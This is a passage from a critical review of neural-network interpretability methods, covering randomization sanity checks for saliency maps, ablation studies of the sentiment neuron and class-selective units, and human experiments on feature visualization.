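Sundararajan and Taly (2018), Google researchers who had helped to invent integrated gradients, raised some of the first objections. In *A Note about*, they replied to an early workshop version of the study, which had reported rank correlations of nearly 1 between integrated gradients maps of handwritten digits before and after randomization. They attributed the high correlations to two choices in the analysis.

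About 80% of the pixels in such an image are black, and with a black baseline their entries in the saliency map are exactly zero for any network. These shared zeros inflate the correlation. Two lists of 784 random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if the same half of the positions in each list is set to zero. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the non-black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. The remaining correlation came from multiplying by the input, since multiplying the digit by two different sets of random numbers gave results with a correlation of 0.424.

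The other choice was to ignore the signs of the attributions. When the signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero, so Adebayo and colleagues' full study reported results both with and without them. This is a clear case of researcher degrees of freedom, because one defensible decision could change the result from almost perfect similarity to none. But Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the study had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, and they agreed that people look at the pictures, not the numbers.

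The result also varies with the type of data. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients without the final multiplication by the input. On photographs, this nearly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization. On film reviews, the maps changed with or without the multiplication.

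Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of task had biased the test against guided backpropagation. When an image contains only a digit, a correct map should highlight the digit, but a random network may produce the same map because there is nothing else to highlight. In that case, the similarity is weak evidence against the method. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for a random network and mainly the espresso for the trained one.

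This refutes the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the network. It doesn't justify trusting the X-ray maps, because a doctor needs a method that responds to the network on X-rays. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence is also limited to example maps that they compared by eye, a practice the original test was meant to improve on. They accept that a map must depend on the network, but worry that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

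A more technical objection is that noise does well on the test. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, examined the formula for SSIM, which contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a constant. For unrelated noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is small. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore pass with a high score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

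Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should keep some of its structure after randomization. If only the upper layers are randomized, anything the intact lower layers ignore still cannot affect the output. Strongly active channels also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of channels is at least five times as active as another group of the same size. If the strong group's total contribution through a random layer is positive, the weak group's total will exceed it at most about 6% of the time. In some networks, activations can also bypass a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one such layer in ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

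They then blurred the regions that each method marked as most important and measured how far the network's score fell. By this measure, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the layers, clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients. The order was roughly reversed on the randomization test. Several of Binder's co-authors had developed LRP and so had an interest in the outcome. The team acknowledges that blurring is also flawed, because it creates images unlike those the network learned from. They recommend using randomization to check whether a map responds to the network at all, but not to rank the methods that pass.

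### Whether the maps help people

A saliency map can depend on the network and still be useless. Leavitt and Morcos cite two studies that tested whether explanations help people predict what a network will do.

In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) used a network that answers questions about photographs, such as "What room is this?". Online workers guessed either whether the network would answer correctly or which of 1,000 possible answers it would give. Each worker saw one question with 100 photographs, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some workers received feedback after each practice guess, and some of those also saw one of three explanations: a Grad-CAM map, a map of the network's attention to the image and question, or a chart of its confidence in its top five answers.

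Feedback raised accuracy from 63% to 76% when workers predicted success or failure, and from 21% to 51% when they predicted the exact answer. Adding an explanation did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount, but the study had only 14 people for each combination of task and explanation, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The follow-up, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), had 280 workers across all conditions and also tested explanations without feedback, again with no significant benefit.

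The Grad-CAM maps did contain useful information. A small network given the question and the map predicted failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one given the question and ordinary image features. But the network learned from tens of thousands of examples, whereas people had 50. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

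The second study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), found a small benefit from saliency maps. Participants were 64 people with technical backgrounds, who predicted whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, they saw 12 similar photographs with the network's results. Four equal groups saw these examples with LRP maps, with the network's numerical scores, with both, or with neither.

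Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time and those without 55.1% (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one photograph in 14. The scores had no significant effect. With or without maps, participants did worse than if they had answered "yes" every time, which would have been right 71% of the time because the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. They did worst on the network's mistakes, predicting fewer than half of them correctly.

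The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. Among participants who saw maps, 84% of the features mentioned were ones a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% among participants who did not. Alqaraawi and colleagues suspect that the maps may draw attention away from lighting, contrast and other properties that no single region of the image can show.

Leavitt and Morcos suggest that saliency maps may fail to help people because they look meaningful but are unrelated to the network. These two studies don't support that explanation very well. Grad-CAM had passed the randomization tests but gave no measurable help, while LRP, which scores poorly on them, helped a little. More likely, the maps are hard to use because each one covers a single image, and people must work out for themselves what it implies about the next image.

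### The test in 2026

The randomization test is now a routine check, often reported in a paper's appendix, and researchers also use comparison with a random network as a control for sparse autoencoders. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting such methods, calls the test necessary but not sufficient. Passing it does little to distinguish one method from another. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed on a simple artificial dataset, and in *READ* (2026), which introduces a method for explaining video classifiers, randomization substantially changed the maps from all the methods compared. *READ* still highlights that its own method had the lowest correlation in seven of nine settings, the kind of ranking that Binder and colleagues advised against.

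Other researchers have taken the criticism into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but drops SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats the test as one diagnostic among several. The result still depends heavily on the choice of measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a medical image classifier, one method's maps before and after randomization had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical except for overall brightness. Yet the areas marked as the most important tenth of the image in each map overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would produce.

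The test can still reveal a problem in maps that otherwise look successful. *FedXCrop* (2026) applied it to a network that identifies crop diseases in photographs, using 40 apple images. After the final classifier was randomized, the rank correlation with the original maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. Some similarity is expected under Binder and colleagues' argument, because most of the network was still intact. But SmoothGrad had also been better at pointing to the diseased spots, which *FedXCrop* warns may partly reflect how visible the spots are in the photograph, regardless of what the classifier has learned.

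## The sentiment neuron and class-selective units: does a striking unit matter to the network?

Researchers who want to know how a network works in general, not just why it gave one output, have often looked for single units with a clear meaning. This practice is Leavitt and Morcos's other case study, and one of their main examples is a unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network trained on product reviews.

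### A unit that tracks sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews. They trained it only to predict the next character and gave it no labels showing which reviews were favourable. The network reads a text one character at a time and updates its units after each, so their final values serve as a summary of the text.

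Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones by these final values. On a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, it was right 91.8% of the time; the previous record was 90.2%. One unit stood out among those the classifier relied on. On longer film reviews from the website IMDB, its values formed two clusters, one for favourable reviews and one for unfavourable ones. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together.

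They also intervened on the unit, holding it at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews one character at a time. The reviews tended to be favourable at +1 and unfavourable at −1. This is causal evidence, but they gave only a short list of random samples and did not count how often the sentiment came out as intended. One of the reviews meant to be negative begins "Great little item". They also gave no baseline, such as the effect of holding another unit at an extreme value.

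Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit represents almost all the information about sentiment that the network retains. OpenAI's public announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), said the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal". The accuracy figures support this in the sense that the unit is nearly enough by itself to classify sentiment, but they don't show that the other 4,095 units contain little information about it. Those units could hold much of the same information, just as two thermometers in one room each contain almost all the information about its temperature.

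Leavitt and Morcos worry that findings like the sentiment neuron encourage people to assume that the unit is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's behaviour, and that the rest of the network works the same way. They point to the many studies that the sentiment neuron influenced. Those studies show that the idea was popular, but not exactly what readers concluded from it.

### What happened without the sentiment neuron

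Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the sentiment neuron adds. They trained the sentiment classifier on the final values of all the units, of all the units except the sentiment neuron, and of the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in each case on four collections of reviews.

| Reviews | All units | Without the sentiment neuron | Sentiment neuron alone |
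|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| Full-length film reviews (IMDB) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron never lowered accuracy by more than 0.66 percentage points, and on one collection accuracy rose slightly. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron alone.

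They concluded that the neuron does not contain all or most of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment, but their own figures suggest otherwise. Guessing would be right about half the time on the film review sentences, so the full classifier beats guessing by about 42 percentage points and the neuron alone by about 39. The neuron contains most of the usable information, and so do the other units taken together. OpenAI's statement is therefore compatible with the ablation results, but its natural reading, that sentiment is stored in one place, is wrong.

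The experiment also does not show whether the original network uses the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier, but left the network that predicts text intact. Retraining can greatly change the result. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to identify the part of speech of English words from the activations of a translation network, with 93.5% accuracy. When they kept only the 10% of neurons ranked least important to the classifier and set the rest to zero, accuracy fell to 15.8%. When they retrained the classifier on those same neurons, accuracy rose to 80.6%. A network that has already learned to use a unit may therefore still depend on it heavily, even if a retrained classifier can easily replace it.

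Leavitt and Morcos overlook this when they write that ablating the sentiment neuron barely affects "the network's ability to detect and label sentiment". A direct test would hold the neuron at a neutral value while the network predicts the text of real reviews, and measure whether its predictions get worse, especially for words such as "great" and "terrible".

When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of each film review sentence, the accuracy of a classifier that used each unit's final value fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole text was hardly affected. The final values therefore depend heavily on the last words the network has processed. This test covered all the units together, but it fits Radford and colleagues' own description of the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment. It is probably more accurate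 to say that the neuron tracks the sentiment of recent text than that it tracks whether the review is favourable.

### Ablation inside language networks

Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the networks themselves. They trained several networks on the same task and ranked each neuron by how closely its activations matched those of some neuron in another network, assuming that important neurons recur. Removing the top 50 neurons from a translation network lowered its BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5. BLEU measures how closely translations match human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. The pattern was similar in networks that predict text.

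Leavitt and Morcos cite this study as evidence that neurons selective for linguistic features matter more than others, but the ranking behind these figures does not depend on what the neurons respond to. Dalvi and colleagues separately ranked neurons by how much they reveal about a word's part of speech or meaning. Removing the top neurons hurt translation less than removing those that recurred most across networks, but more than removing those that recurred least. Dalvi and colleagues did not compare the top neurons with random neurons or with neurons that reveal little about language, so this is only modest evidence that linguistic selectivity makes a neuron important.

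The effect of ablating a single neuron may also depend on the property being studied. Dalvi and colleagues found that a couple of neurons held most of the information about names of months, while information about nouns and verbs was spread over several dozen. Ablating one neuron is therefore more likely to have a visible effect for months than for nouns or verbs.

### Class selectivity and importance

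To find out whether striking units matter in general, researchers need a measure they can apply to every unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted one from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_−max) / (μ_max + μ_−max)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class of images that activates it most, and μ_−max is its average activation on all other classes. If a unit averages 6 on bicycles and 2 on everything else, its selectivity is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that responds equally to all classes scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

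Morcos and colleagues ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of this correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, removing selective units was no more damaging than removing unselective ones. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance, and that studying highly selective units may mislead researchers about how networks work.

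Their measure of damage covered all classes at once, which can hide what a specialized unit does. If a network distinguishes 1,000 equally common classes and removing one unit makes it fail on every bicycle, that failure lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In a follow-up, Bolei Zhou and colleagues looked at classes separately. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) summarizes their finding as a small number of units dominating the accuracy of particular classes. Removing the ten most informative units for a class from one layer of an image network reduced the probability of detecting that class by more than 40% on average. Accuracy on other classes sometimes rose, so overall accuracy could stay almost the same. However, the class whose accuracy fell was not always the one the unit was selective for, so a unit's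 selectivity is an imperfect guide even to its effects on individual classes.

In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) removed units cumulatively, in order of selectivity or of how much information each unit gives about the class, because they were concerned that redundancy hides the importance of single units. When they ranked the units of all layers together, neither measure reliably identified the important ones, in line with Morcos and colleagues' results. When they ranked each layer separately, removing the most selective or informative units generally did the most damage.

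Both patterns can hold in the same network. Suppose the first layer has two units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.3, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points, respectively. The second layer has two units with selectivities of 0.6 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across the whole network, more selective units tend to matter less. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Amjad and colleagues explain that early units tend to be unselective but essential, because all later layers build on them, whereas later units are more selective and often redundant. In one layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 units to destroy its ability to classify, even though 100 of those units were enough to preserve it.

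This can't fully explain the conflict, though Amjad and colleagues thought it did. Morcos and colleagues had also examined the layers of their photograph networks separately, and still found no positive relationship. Batch normalization may account for the rest. Those networks used it, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak relationship in networks trained with it.

### Training networks to be less selective

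Ablating units in a finished network cannot show whether it needed to learn selective units in the first place, so Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, intervened during training instead. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, and they added a term to it:

loss = cross-entropy − α × μ_SI

Cross-entropy measures how far the network's answers are from the correct ones. μ_SI is the average selectivity of the units, computed within each layer and then averaged across layers. The researcher chooses α, and a negative value penalizes selectivity. With α = −1, a cross-entropy of 1.20 and an average selectivity of 0.35, the loss is 1.20 + 0.35 = 1.55. If selectivity drops to 0.22 while cross-entropy stays at 1.20, the loss falls to 1.42, so training favours that solution. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, whose units must be selective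 for classes.

They also set out what each possible result would mean. If selectivity is necessary, penalizing it should reduce accuracy. If it is harmful, accuracy should rise, and if it is irrelevant, nothing should change. They trained 20 networks at each setting, and the results differed somewhat between three types of network:

- ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, improved from 51.57% to 53.60% when its average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. With selectivity down to 0.12, it was about as accurate as without the penalty, and below 0.10 it became worse.
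- ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, could lose 60% of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy. Reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, cost about 2 percentage points.
- A network similar to VGG16, also trained on CIFAR-10, lost 0.5 points when its selectivity fell by a factor of 5, and about 1 point when it fell by a factor of 10.

Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all three networks. ResNet18's accuracy dropped significantly even at the smallest reward and fell to about 25% at the largest. In a later study, Leavitt and Morcos found that less selective networks were also more robust to corrupted images.

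A network could satisfy the penalty by spreading its selectivity over combinations of units, so that no single unit looked selective. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. Stronger penalties reduced this maximum too, so the networks had not simply moved all their selectivity into combinations. In the last two layers before the output, however, the maximum barely changed, so information specific to single classes was still available there even though the individual units had become less selective.

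### What follows for claims about units

These experiments are good evidence that image classifiers don't need units devoted to single classes. Leavitt and Morcos go further and suggest that class selectivity "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks function. Their penalty shows that a network can learn to do without most of its selectivity, but an ordinary network, trained without the penalty, may still use its selective units. Ablation is still the more relevant experiment for explaining a particular network, despite its problems with redundancy, because it tests what that network does.

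The results also don't count against claims about what a unit responds to. The sentiment neuron's existence is well established, whether or not the neuron matters to the network. Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of OpenAI's network and Nvidia trained another, and both copies also developed a neuron that strongly predicts sentiment.

Class selectivity is also a narrow measure. In a network with ten classes, five of which have wheels, a perfect wheel detector might have an average activation of 6 on each of those five and 0 on the others. Its μ_−max would then be (4 × 6)/9, or about 2.7, and its selectivity only 0.38. A unit that responds to one bicycle in a hundred and to nothing else would score 1. The measure doesn't apply to the sentiment neuron, because that neuron's activation can be negative. Averages of 0.6 on favourable reviews and −0.4 on unfavourable ones would give it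 a selectivity of 1.0/0.2 = 5, when the maximum is supposed to be 1.

Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results might not carry over to features. In another researcher's experiments on image networks, removing units that were highly selective for edge orientation did more damage than removing less selective ones, which suggests that the results don't always carry over. In their later ladder of hypotheses, Leavitt and Morcos ask for this kind of test, with a named feature and a prediction about the inputs that contain it.

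### Selectivity as a by-product of training

If networks can do without class-selective units, it is puzzling that they learn them. Ranadive and colleagues (*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, 2023) found that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the training data, then falls quickly and settles at a level specific to each layer. Ablating selective units did much more damage during the early peak than later in training. They concluded that the selective units in a finished network are left over from a stage of training when they were useful.

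This is hard to reconcile with the experiments that penalized selectivity during training, in which ResNet18 became more accurate. How much a network needs selective units early on may depend on its design, its data, and the strength of the penalty.

In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues used this history to argue that researchers should study how networks develop during training, because a finished network may contain structures that no longer do much. In their account, selective neurons first looked promising for interpretability, then turned out to damage performance, and finally proved to be a side effect of training. The claim about performance is too strong, because only one of Leavitt and Morcos's three networks became more accurate when they reduced its selectivity. Biderman and colleagues also call these neurons "monosemantic", meaning that each has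 a single meaning, but a unit such as the wheel detector can have a single meaning without being selective for a class.

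## Feature visualization: do optimized images tell people what a unit responds to?

Researchers who say that a unit detects fur or wheels usually support the claim with pictures, and since 2017 many of these have been optimized images. The method dates from 2009, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made the images much clearer and published them for every channel of the image network GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. A channel is a set of units that apply the same filter at different positions in the image, and most of the studies below treat a whole channel as one unit.

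In the accompanying announcement, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the team wrote that they could visualize what every neuron in the network detects. But the article itself warns that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". An obvious test is whether someone who has seen the images can predict what else will activate the unit, but researchers didn't publish such a test for units inside the network until three years later.

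### How to make an optimized image

The researcher first chooses an objective, the number that the image should maximize. It may be the activation of one neuron or a whole channel, or the score for a class such as "bicycle". For classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert preferred the raw score to the final probability, because an image can raise the probability of "bicycle" just by making every other class less likely.

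A program then starts from random noise and calculates the gradient of the objective for each pixel. A saliency map would display this gradient, but here the program uses it to change the image:

new image = old image + η × ∂a/∂x

Here a is the activation, x is the image, and η is the step size. Suppose a unit receives four neighbouring pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and its weights are 3, −1, 3 and −1. The gradient is then (3, −1, 3, −1). If the image starts as (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5), the activation is 1.6. With η = 0.1, the first step changes the image to (0.8, 0.5, 0.7, 0.4) and raises the activation to 3.6. After a few more steps the pixels reach their limits at (1, 0, 1, 0), where the activation is 6. In a real network the gradient changes along with the image, so the program recalculates it at each step. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 steps.

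The result in this example is a pattern of fine stripes, which is misleading because on photographs the unit mostly detects light areas. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar brightness, and if all four have brightness b, the activation is 4b. Real networks have the same problem on a larger scale. Without further constraints, optimization fills the image with noise and fine patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life.

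Researchers therefore add a regularizer, a rule that favours more natural images. One kind subtracts a penalty for differences between neighbouring pixels. The stripes contain three differences of 1 and a plain white image contains none, so with a penalty of strength λ, the stripes score 6 − 3λ and the white image scores 4. At λ = 0.25 the stripes still score higher, at 5.25, but at λ = 1.5 they score only 1.5. Another kind of regularizer shifts, rotates or resizes the image slightly before each step. Shifting the stripes by one pixel turns them into (0, 1, 0, 1) and the activation drops to zero, while a white image stays white.

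A third approach uses a separate model of what photographs look like. It produces the most realistic pictures, but Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert caution that it may be unclear which parts of a picture come from the network being studied and which from the other model.

This gives researchers a lot of freedom. In the example, the unit looks like a detector of stripes or of light depending on λ, and no property of the unit determines the correct value. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges this and places the methods on a spectrum from no regularization, which yields noise, to the strongest possible regularization, which amounts to searching for dataset examples.

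A single image may also show only one of several things that activate the unit. To find the others, the program can optimize several images together and add a diversity term to the objective:

C = −Σₐ Σ_b≠a (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖)

Gₐ is a list with one number for each pair of channels in a layer. The number is large if image a activates both channels strongly in the same places. The fraction measures how similar two of these lists are. For two images, C is −2 if the lists match, and 0 if one image activates only a fur channel and the other only an eye channel. The program adjusts the images to increase C, so it favors images with less similar lists.

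### Causes and their companions

The main argument for optimizing images instead of collecting photographs is that optimization separates the features that activate a unit from those that merely appear alongside them. Dog eyes nearly always appear in photographs as part of dog faces, so the photographs that activate a unit most may not show whether it responds to the eye or the face. An optimized image should contain a face only if the face raises the activation.

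There is good reason to expect optimized images to be informative, but they are also shaped by the regularizer and by the diversity term, which pushes the images to differ from one another. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert acknowledge that this push can cause unrelated things, such as eyes, to appear in the images.

One of their examples shows the method working well. The first optimized image for a unit contained two eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responds to the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers changed the description to the texture of fur. The dataset examples broadly agreed, and even included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. This was a real test because the dataset examples could have contradicted the new description, although the researchers chose the unit and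 judged the match by eye.

Another of their examples is unit 55 in layer mixed4e, the cat-and-car neuron that Cammarata and Nanda argued about in 2026. With the diversity term, its optimized images showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called this a strange mixture of ideas and took it as a sign that single neurons may not be the right units for understanding networks.

The images are good evidence that the neuron doesn't respond only to cats, but they don't show whether it responds to three kinds of object or, as Cammarata proposed, to one shape that all three share.

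### The neuron that likes static

Leavitt and Morcos took their example of a neuron that detects static, whose optimal image may be a grey square, from Huszár's *Gaussian Distributions are Soap Bubbles*, an early reply to the article.

The optimal image might be grey if a neuron's activation is the logarithm of an image's probability density under random noise. Let x be the differences between an image's pixels and mid-grey, and suppose that in noise these differences independently follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is then proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), where ‖x‖ is the image's distance from plain grey, so the activation is highest at x = 0, the grey square. Yet nearly all noise images lie in a thin shell far from that point.

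Gradient ascent would start from random noise, which is exactly what the neuron detects, and erase it. The gradient of −‖x‖²/2 is −x, so with a step size of 0.05, every step reduces the contrast by 5%, and after 100 steps less than 1% of it remains.

Huszár criticized the argument about causes. When an optimized image looks different from the top photographs, the difference alone doesn't show that the photographs were misleading and the neuron detects something else, because the maximum of a function can look nothing like the typical cases. People also have no experience of such extreme images, so they may be unable to tell whether one is right.

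The neuron is hypothetical, and whether its optimal image is a grey square depends on how it detects noise. If it only measured the contrast between neighbouring pixels, its optimal image would be noisy. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether optimized images mislead people about real units.

### Experiments with people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units in the middle layers of InceptionV1. Participants saw two photographs, one that activated a unit very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to say which was which. As a guide, they had nine other images that activated the unit strongly and nine that did so weakly. These guide images were either optimized images or photographs.

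In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. They also answered 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any reference images, they did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for optimized images and 91% for photographs. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, as readers of papers often do, their accuracy was about 65% with an optimized image and 73% with a photograph.

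Optimized images therefore tell people something about what a unit responds to. But the photographs worked better, which surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included them only as a simple baseline.

The study also addresses the charge of cherry-picking. Participants did slightly better on units hand-picked for looking especially interpretable, most of them from a selection in *Feature Visualization*, than on randomly chosen units, but the difference was not statistically significant. Borowski and colleagues concluded that hand-picking is a minor issue. This comparison had only ten participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect, but probably not a large one.

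Borowski and colleagues reasonably argue that explanations are supposed to show how units behave on natural images, in reply to the possible objection that photographs have an unfair advantage as a guide to other photographs. A more serious limitation is that people can do the task without knowing what causes the unit to respond. If all nine reference photographs show bicycles on roads, a participant can correctly choose a car on a road over a cat on a sofa without knowing whether the unit responds to wheels or to asphalt. Optimized images are supposed to be better at separating these two possible causes.

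The same group therefore designed a second task, described in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021). On the project page, they thank Olah and others for comments that stimulated the study. They reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit to activate should be able to predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of the picture. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. For a wheel detector, one square might hide a wheel and the other a patch of road. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more.

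The experiment had five groups of 50 online workers. Four groups each saw nine reference images of a different type: optimized images, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred except in the most important area. The fifth group saw none. Accuracy with optimized images was 68% according to the paper's abstract and 67% according to its results section. It was 66% to 67% with the other three types and 60% without reference images.

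The only statistically significant difference was between having reference images and not having them. Even that benefit was small, since workers could have been right 63% of the time by always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and did only slightly better than the workers, so lack of effort doesn't explain the low scores.

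This was a fair test of the argument about causes because it specified a result that would have supported the argument. That result did not appear. However, all the squares were 90 pixels wide, and a square that size may hide most of a dog's face along with the eye. The experiment is good evidence that optimized images give people no general advantage over photographs, but weaker evidence that they never help to isolate a cause.

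### Newer networks and harder photographs

Both experiments used a network from 2014, and later networks might be easier to understand. For instance, a larger network has more units, so it might be able to give each feature its own. To test this, *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task with nine networks. The largest had 13 times as many weights as GoogLeNet, and two had learned from 400 million images instead of about one million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, but only 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

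None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet. With photographs as the guide, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and slightly less often for the most recent designs than for the oldest. Optimized images were considerably more helpful for a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its input, but photographs were still more helpful for every network.

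The most important result came from a slightly harder version of the task. The two photographs to choose between had been the most extreme in the collection. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced them with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile. In a collection of a million photographs, one at that percentile still activates the unit more strongly than 990,000 others. Accuracy fell sharply when photographs were the guide, and almost to the level of guessing when optimized images were.

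This supports Leavitt and Morcos's warning that the strongest examples may not be typical. Zimmermann and colleagues considered whether the harder task was unfair, because a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to another at lower ones. They thought this unlikely, since the activations formed a smooth distribution with a single peak. But a unit that responds strongly to wheels and weakly to roads could also produce a smooth distribution. If some units do behave this way, the task is still fair, because it shows that people who have seen only the top images don't know what the unit does most of the time.

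Such experiments are too expensive to run on whole networks. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) therefore developed a score that a computer can calculate for each unit, and found that it correlates well with the human results. An earlier version of the work, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that the score also ranks the networks much as people did.

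*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) introduces several automated measures, including how clearly a unit's example images share a theme and whether they show several unrelated things. User studies compared these measures with people's judgments. Automated scores make it practical to report on every unit instead of a chosen few, which removes one opportunity for cherry-picking. But a clear theme, such as bicycles on roads, doesn't show which part of the scene the unit responds to.

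### Whether networks process optimized images like photographs

People might do poorly with optimized images because the images are hard to read or because the images misrepresent what the network responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested for the second problem without human participants. They made optimized images for the output units of InceptionV1, each of which is known to stand for one class. If the optimized image for "cat" shows what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

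They measured this with a correlation between activations in each layer, rescaled as

similarity = (r_optimized − r_different) / (r_same − r_different)

Here r_same is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, r_different is the average between photographs of different classes, and r_optimized is the average between photographs and the optimized image for their class. If these are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.32 in some layer, the similarity is 0.02/0.2 = 0.1. In that layer, the optimized image for the cat class is only slightly more similar to cat photographs than aeroplane photographs are.

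The similarity was close to zero through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

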